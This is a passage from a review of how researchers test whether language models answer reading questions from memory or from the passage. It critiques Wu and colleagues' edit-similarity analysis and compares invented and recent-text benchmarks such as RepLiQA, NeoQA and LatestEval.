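There is also some doubt about which BoolQ items the team used. In their September 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues wrote that they had filtered every benchmark, but in the version published that November they wrote that they had not filtered BoolQ. Both versions give the same figures of 71.1 and 12.5 per cent. The filtering matters because a model that falls back on the answers it gives without the passage will score close to zero on filtered items, not 50 per cent.

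### A steep slope from two bins

Small bins can also distort the slopes. The lines appear to give each bin equal weight, however few items it contains. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent right in each of the top eight bins, 25 per cent in the next and 12.5 per cent in the lowest. Suppose also that the two lowest bins have eight items each. The fitted slope is about 50 and the correlation is 0.70, close to the mean that Wu and colleagues report. Yet only the 16 items in the two lowest bins depart from a flat line, and the model got three of them right.

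The items in a bin are not independent either. One edited passage can have several questions, and one original passage can have many edited versions. SQuAD 2.0 has 914 edited passages for 466 originals, or about two each, but the same table gives an average of 17.82 per passage. Presumably the same text is counted again each time an editor restores it after someone else's change. If so, a few disputed paragraphs could make up much of a bin, and ordinary confidence intervals would understate the uncertainty.

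The filter removed more than half of the items in SQuAD 2.0 but only 2 to 6 per cent of those in SQuAD 1.1, although both benchmarks use the same articles. This is probably because the passage-free prompt also allowed the answer "unanswerable", which is correct for about half of SQuAD 2.0's questions. When a model abstained on one of these because it had no passage, its answer was marked correct and the item was dropped. The remaining questions were mostly answerable, so the steepest reported slope comes from a benchmark that had lost most of the items on which abstaining is correct.

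### Are the edited passages harder?

The bins contain different mixtures of passages, and some edits damage the text. The team kept vandalised revisions to study natural changes of every kind. In one example from the earlier study, a vandal garbled the numeral in "World War II" in a paragraph about urban sprawl in Jacksonville, Florida. The question was what the city suffered from after World War I, and the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. Two of the older models correctly abstained on the original passage but answered "rapid urban sprawl" after the edit. It is hard to see how memorisation could explain this mistake.

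As with TriviaQA's documents, an edited passage can contain the reference answer without supporting it. If an editor cut the El Alamein text down to "El Alamein is a town in Egypt", the item would stay in the test because the word "Egypt" remained, though the passage would no longer mention a battle. A person would probably still answer "Egypt", whereas a cautious model might abstain, so the human check could miss this kind of damage. In the earlier study, people checked 210 passages in which an edit had caused a model to fail. They could still find the answer in 86 per cent of them, so a missing or unclear answer explains about one in seven of those failures.

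Steady human accuracy shows that people could cope with the edited passages, but it does not show that the passages stayed equally hard for a small language model. Doctoral students can ignore a typo or a missing sentence. A model with a few billion parameters may do worse on messy text even if it has never seen a cleaner version.

When both versions of a passage had to exceed 500 characters, the size of an edit had almost no correlation with failure, and scores on SQuAD barely moved. After the team dropped that minimum, accuracy fell steeply as the distance between versions grew. The contrast between the two studies is further evidence that short or damaged passages caused the drop, but it is not proof, because the studies also differ in their models and in how they measure change.

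Memorisation also does not easily explain the shallow slope on HotpotQA. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording may prompt broader reasoning, offsetting some of the loss. In MemoReason, however, replacing familiar details reduced performance on inference questions more than on extractive ones. A simpler possible explanation is that each HotpotQA prompt also contains eight irrelevant paragraphs, which the team left unedited, so an edit changes a smaller share of the text.

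Wu and colleagues found that the decline persisted when they used three other embedding models, tested base models, or asked the models to reason step by step, so it is not peculiar to MiniLM, to instruction training or to answering without such reasoning. They also searched the complete training data, or in some cases only the pretraining data, for exact copies of the edited passages, and found at most 8.69 per cent of them for any model and benchmark. Such copies would tend to hide a familiarity effect, because the model would already have seen the edited version. These checks do not address the main objection, because a passage that has lost a necessary sentence is still missing it whichever embedding model measures the change.

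### Similarity as a measure of exposure

Even with undamaged passages, similarity to one Wikipedia article would be only a rough guide to what a model has seen. A reworded account of El Alamein may differ greatly from the article but closely resemble many history pages elsewhere in the training data. Wu and colleagues compared passages only with Wikipedia text under the same title, and their search for exact copies could not find other accounts of the same facts.

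Research on other benchmarks gives little reason to expect similarity alone to raise scores. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) compared items from two collections of language tasks with all the documents in two pretraining collections. Within a task, models were no more likely to answer an item correctly if it closely resembled a training document. Different measures of similarity also did not agree with one another. They caution that all the tasks may have been so similar to the training data that the differences did not matter, and they tested no model above about 7 billion parameters.

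They did find a link when they kept the task the same and translated it out of English, the main language of the training data. Wu's study also follows versions of the same passage. But a translation, like a damaged passage, is harder for reasons unrelated to whether the model saw a particular text.

Fine-tuning experiments also distinguish the effect of seeing a benchmark's content from the effect of seeing similar items. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on items whose embeddings were close to those of benchmark items but whose content differed, and scores did not improve as they had with reworded items.

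Embeddings are also sensitive to where text appears in a document, as well as to its meaning. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) found that inserting irrelevant text at the start of a document, or deleting text there, lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3 per cent more than the same change at the end. Two equally large edits to a passage could therefore put it in different bins.

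Text length also affects similarity scores, at least for some embedding models. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With BGE, the average similarity between comments was 0.452 at 10 words and 0.612 at 150, but with mpnet it hardly changed. Wu and colleagues found the decline with both mpnet and a smaller version of BGE, so this bias is unlikely to explain all of it. But cutting a passage also removes content, which should make it less similar to the article by any reasonable measure and harder to answer questions from.

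### What a better test would hold constant

A fairer comparison would use two versions of a passage, each checked by a person. The versions would be the same length, come with the same question and state the answer equally clearly. The comparison would exclude vandalism and count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Comparing versions of the same passage, rather than bins of different passages, would also prevent a few difficult articles from producing a slope.

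One version might still be harder to read than the other. To correct for this, an experimenter needs two models, one trained on version A and the other on version B. Suppose the first scores 80 per cent on A and 70 on B, and the second scores 72 on A and 68 on B. Both do worse on B, so B is probably harder. If h is the extra difficulty of B and f is what each model gains from its familiar version, then

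80 − 70 = h + f

72 − 68 = h − f

which gives h = 7 and f = 3. Familiarity is worth 3 points here, although the first model's results alone would have suggested 10. This assumes that B is equally harder for both models and that familiarity helps both by the same amount.

Developers copy Wikipedia at different times, so two models may have been trained on different versions of the same passage. Dolly was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, and the OLMo models were trained on later collections. Some passages will have changed in between, and a search of the collections could confirm which version each model was trained on.

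The same method could be replicated on stronger models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models lag behind proprietary ones, whose training data they could not examine, and no such replication seems to have appeared. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would be a good candidate. A replication should also report changes on individual items, because an unchanged average can conceal them. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that irrelevant text in the prompt can flip a model's individual answers while its overall accuracy looks stable. Where no suitable pair of models exists, researchers can use documents that no model has seen in any version.

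## Testing on documents written after training or invented for the test

If neither a passage nor the facts in it existed before a model's training ended, the model cannot recall the answers. Researchers find such passages in recent publications, or have people or language models invent them. A news report from last week is natural text, but it will mention older facts that a model may know, such as which party the mayor belongs to. An invented report can avoid those facts, and it doesn't become common knowledge over time. But people may contradict themselves when they invent a report, and a language model may fill one with details that other models can guess.

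### RepLiQA

RepLiQA has 17,954 invented documents and 89,770 questions. Monteiro and colleagues hired a data company, whose 80 to 90 writers in India produced documents of about 970 words on 17 topics, including company policies and neighbourhood stories. One document describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions about each document after reading only an automatic summary of it, and a third group looked for the answers in the full text. About a fifth of the questions can't be answered from the document, and a model should respond "unanswerable" to these.

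The writers were not supposed to use language models, but some probably did. The team found 130 documents with what look like unfilled placeholders, such as "[Your Company]", and 25 that end with a note that the conclusion was left out at the user's request.

Monteiro's team divided the documents at random into five splits and released them one by one between June 2024 and June 2025. The team tested 18 models on the first split and compared the results with those on TriviaQA, using Wikipedia articles as the documents for TriviaQA. It also asked six models the questions without giving them the documents. The table gives word recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output. The RepLiQA figures without documents cover only the answerable questions.

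| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Small | 84.3 | 80.9 | 64.4 | 23.2 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |

Without the documents, three of the six models did better on TriviaQA, perhaps because the documents contain distracting material, but all six did much worse on RepLiQA. GPT-4o's word recall on RepLiQA fell from 60.9 to 8.6, so it was clearly using the documents when it had them.

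The scores without documents are above zero partly because longer answers tend to score higher on word recall. When asked what a fictional Dr Moreno had noted about lack of sleep, GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph on sleep and mental health that contained most of the words in the reference answer. Some questions can also be answered from real-world knowledge, such as what the banshee is an omen of in folklore (death). Exact matches without documents were below 1 per cent for all six models.

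GPT-4o may also have answered some TriviaQA questions from memory. It scored 86.8 per cent, but the Wikipedia documents don't support the answer for about a fifth of the questions, so it could hardly have reached that score by sound reading alone.

### Why the gap does not measure memory

All 16 models with published scores on both benchmarks had lower word recall on RepLiQA. The drop ranged from 8.9 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 40.1 for Cohere's Command R+. Monteiro and colleagues take this as a sign that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents in the prompt. ServiceNow, which funded the work, is more cautious in its own post, calling the explanation "somewhat nuanced".

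The unanswerable questions could explain much of the gap. The RepLiQA scores with documents appear to include them, and TriviaQA has no such category. Suppose a model's word recall is 80 per cent on answerable questions and it abstains on half of the unanswerable ones. If 21 per cent of the questions are unanswerable, its overall score is 0.79 × 80 + 0.21 × 50 = 73.7. The unanswerable questions lower its score by about 6 points without any change in how well it finds answers.

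The reference answers differ too. TriviaQA's are usually names, while many of RepLiQA's are phrases or whole sentences, which are harder to reproduce word for word. By F1, which also penalises superfluous words, four of the 16 models did better on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA. Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 was 33.2 on TriviaQA and 55.4 on RepLiQA, presumably because it wrote a sentence where TriviaQA's reference answer was a name. Since the gap between the two datasets can change sign with the scoring rule, it can't be a measure of memory. Document length may instead make TriviaQA harder, since many Wikipedia articles are longer than 970 words and so harder to search.

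Monteiro's team names Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and Snowflake's Arctic as models that performed similarly on TriviaQA and RepLiQA. They are also the only three models with a word recall below 80 on TriviaQA. Their gaps are small mainly because they did worse than the other models on the familiar material in TriviaQA, although Claude 3 Sonnet was also second best on RepLiQA. Mistral Large is a better example of a model that copes with unseen documents, since it had the highest word recall on RepLiQA, 14.5 points below its TriviaQA score.

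Differences in difficulty can outweigh any help from memory. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports results on CL-bench, a set of tasks that a model must solve from material in its prompt. The baseline model solved 17.5 per cent of tasks based on fictional material and 9.0 per cent of those based on public documents. The paper suggests that the public documents may come with harder tasks. To control for such differences, Tighidet and colleagues paired each invented document with a real one of the same structure.

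### NeoQA and the use of evidence

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NeoQA*, had GPT-4o invent 15 timelines of ten news events each, then write 1,800 articles about the events. They checked the names in the timelines against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. To stop GPT-4o from retelling a real story under new names, they had it propose several incompatible next events at each step and chose one at random.

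In one timeline, a blogger called Selvia Renek publishes an exposé of a food company under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. A later article reports that Renek doubts whether a new certification programme will be robust enough. One question is what the #SourcingScandal author doubted about the programme. A reader needs the first article to identify Renek and the second to learn what Renek doubted.

The researchers could then remove the first article. The answer is still in the prompt, but nothing connects it to the hashtag, so the model should choose "unanswerable". They also wrote questions with a false premise (what did the author doubt about the programme's *cost*?) and questions that ask for more detail than any article gives. The table shows accuracy for the best of the seven open-weight models and for GPT-4 Turbo, which they tested on a sample of 499 questions.

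| Type of question | Correct response | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, all evidence present | Answer | 79.4 | 88 |
| Time between events, all evidence present | Answer | 67.3 | 84 |
| Two-step, evidence missing | Unanswerable | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| Time between events, evidence missing | Unanswerable | 62.1 | 58 |
| False premise | Unanswerable | 38.6 | 15 |
| Too specific | Unanswerable | 26.7 | 15 |

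The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5 32B gets about 73.8 per cent of the answerable questions and 41.5 per cent of the unanswerable ones right, so its score is 2 × 73.8 × 41.5 / (73.8 + 41.5), or about 53. A model that always answers would score zero, even if it got every answerable question right.

When the connecting fact was missing and a model answered anyway, between 70 and 91 per cent of the time it gave the answer that would have been right with all the articles present. The events never happened, so the models could not have recalled this answer and must have picked it because it resembled what the question asked for. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had criticised systems tested on SQuAD 1.1 for the same weakness.

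Glockner's team also gave GPT-4 Turbo the four-option questions without the articles. It answered 24.4 per cent of the questions about time spans correctly, which is about chance, but 53.6 per cent of the two-step questions. The researchers found no obvious giveaways and suspect that a model can predict which details GPT-4o would have made up. On a real benchmark, a similar score without the passages could be wrongly attributed to memory.

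Written answers leave less room for such guessing. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) used the invented documents of FictionalQA and reports accuracy of only 1 to 3 per cent without them. The study also dropped 959 of the 7,500 questions because a strong model could not produce the reference answer from the source document. Glockner's team had removed 42.5 per cent of its questions for a similar reason. The remaining questions are cleaner, but the filtering also limits them to ones that a strong model can answer.

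### Newer models on invented text

The models tested in the original RepLiQA and NeoQA studies are now old. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested 18 more recent models in *Citation Failure*, a study of whether models cite the right source for their answers. They took RepLiQA's last split and put the paragraph with the answer among 19 irrelevant ones. For NeoQA, they used only answerable questions, each with about 20 articles. They also made BoolQ-M, a version of BoolQ with fictional names. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

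| Model | RepLiQA, last split | BoolQ-M | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 85.2 | 87.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.5 | 90.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.2 | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 96.1 |

GPT-5.2's 96.1 per cent on NeoQA is the clearest sign here that a strong model can answer questions about events absent from its training data. On RepLiQA, it scores lower than Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter model is less than 5 points behind. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be worse than the Mistral model at finding an answer in an 84-word paragraph, so strict marking and faulty items probably cause many of the remaining errors. These figures cannot be compared with the 2024 scores because the later task uses single paragraphs and a different measure.

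Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. They had GPT-4o-mini replace the names in HotpotQA items, and rejected any new item that a model could answer without the documents. GPT-5's accuracy without documents fell from 50.0 per cent on the original items to 1.4 per cent on the new ones. With the right documents, accuracy also fell, from 83.8 to 43.2 per cent for GPT-5, from 93.2 to 73.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 81.1 to 51.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

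If scores dropped that much because the models could no longer rely on memory, the effect of memory would be several times larger than MemoReason found with templates that people had checked. But here a small language model made the replacements, and automatic checks compared the structure of the reasoning before and after. A single missed name can make a two-step question unanswerable. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 74 questions, which would give a standard error of nearly 6 points. The 30-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude on the same new items is hard to explain by reading ability, and one of them may decline to answer more often when a text is inconsistent.

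The experiment is more convincing as evidence of how an invented test can fail. Liu and colleagues also asked a language model to write new items, using entirely different names and facts that nobody could know without the documents. The three models still answered between 18 and 53 per cent of these without the documents, depending on which benchmark they imitated. The model that wrote the items had often reused well-known people and places, despite the instruction.

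### LatestEval and the use of recent texts

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) built the *LatestEval* test from introductions to scientific papers, BBC news articles and GitHub project descriptions, all published in the first week of July 2023. They decided what to ask by sorting 1,000 questions that people had put to a chatbot about papers. Nearly half were requests for explanations, details or comparisons, and over a quarter were requests for a summary.

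A program located sentences that explained a term, gave a reason or an example, or made a prediction. GPT-4 extracted the answer from each sentence and wrote a question for it. The researchers then replaced the answer in the passage with a placeholder. For example, they replaced an author's reason for choosing a certain measure with a note that the reason is explained here. The model being tested had to infer the answer from the rest of the text. The method produced 6,899 questions.

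The LatestEval paper tested for contamination by comparing the perplexity of five Meta models on its own passages and on older benchmarks. BoolQ and QuAC passages were about as predictable as Wikipedia text from the training period. SQuAD 2.0 passages were about as predictable as new Wikipedia text for the small models, but more predictable for the larger ones. LatestEval passages were no more predictable than new Wikipedia text. The comparison is only suggestive, because LatestEval includes scientific prose and software manuals, which may be less predictable than an encyclopedia anyway.

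GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 easily beat three smaller models on LatestEval when a language model scored the answers. The paper gave no matched scores on an older benchmark, so this result doesn't show how much memorisation had contributed to scores on older benchmarks.

Deleting the answers also let models use prior knowledge to score higher. A paper from July 2023 may define a statistical method from the 1980s. Once the definition is gone, a model that knows the method from elsewhere has a large advantage over one that has only the passage. Human checkers found about 6 per cent of a sample of questions unanswerable from the text, and Li's team noticed that models sometimes answered these correctly, for example by giving the meaning of a term that the passage no longer explained.

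### New SQuAD questions in 2020

An earlier experiment found almost no drop in scores on new material. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the procedure used to build SQuAD 1.1 as closely as they could. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 prominent articles and paid crowdworkers to write 7,938 questions. They also made three test sets from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and tested more than 100 systems on them.

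| Reader | Original SQuAD (F1) | New Wikipedia passages | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Systems scored an average of 1.5 points lower on the new Wikipedia passages. The human test-takers, who were the researchers themselves, scored 2.7 points lower, so the new questions were probably a little harder. Miller's team found no evidence that years of competition on SQuAD had led to adaptive overfitting, in which developers choose among systems by their scores on one test set until those scores no longer reflect performance on anything else.

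This result doesn't show whether today's models benefit from memory. Miller and colleagues took the new passages from a version of Wikipedia from around June 2016, to match the originals. A model pretrained on Wikipedia, as BERT was, could have been trained on both sets of passages, so any benefit from familiarity would have raised both scores. The official SQuAD test questions were also still secret, and the systems learned the task from SQuAD's training questions, not from a crawl of the whole web. Leaked questions can raise scores, however. Three systems that had trained directly on SQuAD's public development set scored higher on it than their results on the secret test would predict.

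The other test sets show how much a change of material can affect scores without any leak. The systems' average scores fell by 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while human scores fell by at most 3.0. BiDAF, an older system without a pretrained language model, lost 21 points on Amazon reviews, compared with 11.9 for BERT-Large. The system with less knowledge of the world had the larger drop, so a large drop on unfamiliar text is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

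### How unseen tests age

The documents in LatestEval soon stopped being reliably newer than models' training data. Li and colleagues left Llama 2 out of their experiments because its training data reportedly included text from July 2023, the month of the test. Glockner's team studied the same problem with RealTimeQA, a collection of weekly news quizzes. When given no articles, GPT-4 Turbo did better on older quizzes, and its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, although its stated training cutoff was December 2023. The stated cutoff is therefore a poor guide to which events a model knows well.

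A text published after a model's training cutoff can still repeat facts from before it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checking articles from the last quarter of 2025 and found that six models already had the information to judge some of the claims. Some of these claims concerned old events or established policies, and others combined several older facts in a new way. A reading test built on this week's news would have the same problem unless someone checked each question.

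Benchmarks of research papers have a similar weakness. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves papers from 2024 for its test set, on which GPT-5 scored 68.2 for how correct and complete its answers were. When GPT-5 was tested, the papers had been public for a year or more, and so had the reviewers' comments and authors' replies that the questions came from.

Researchers can look for the effect of memory by comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, but a flat result is hard to interpret. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop after the cutoff in eight models on mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months. *LongSocialBench* (2026) found that 18 models did not score systematically higher on Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 than on Hacker News threads from 2026. The two sites differ in style and subject, so one may be harder, and the paper acknowledges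 that it can't rule out contamination. The models also got 38.0 per cent of a subset right from the question alone, compared with 43.9 per cent on the full benchmark with the threads, so the text adds little and having seen it before can't add much either.

Monteiro and colleagues planned for ageing by staggering their releases. They proposed a "leakage gap":

leakage gap = score on the first split − score on the latest split

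RepLiQA assigned documents to its five splits at random, so a model that has seen none of them should score about the same on each. If a model gets 85 on the first split and 80 on the latest, the 5-point difference suggests that the first had leaked into its training data. This is a much cleaner comparison than RepLiQA against TriviaQA, because the splits should differ only in whether the model has seen them. However, no comparison of early and late splits seems to have been published. The last split became public on 9 June 2025, so a newer model may have trained on all five. In that case, the gap between its early and late scores would be close to zero, and its scores would be too high on every split. The method still works for older models whose training ended between two releases.

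Researchers have also trained models on the splits, although Monteiro's team asked people not to. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) tested its systems on the fourth split, which was the newest at the time, and trained one of them on another split. Buchmann and Gurevych trained on the first three. Neither group tested on its training data, but each reuse makes it more likely that copies will end up in collections of training tasks, as happened with DROP and SQuAD.

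Glockner's team published NeoQA in encrypted form, which keeps web crawlers from collecting readable copies but depends on users not reposting the decrypted text. Another approach is to generate new documents for every test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests 33 models this way on invented leases, sales reports and staff records. A program generates the documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers come from the database and no model is needed to find them. The paper reports that scores stay stable from one generated collection to the next. However, leases and staff records are more uniform than Wikipedia articles, so a model's score on them may be weak evidence of how well it would read an unfamiliar history.
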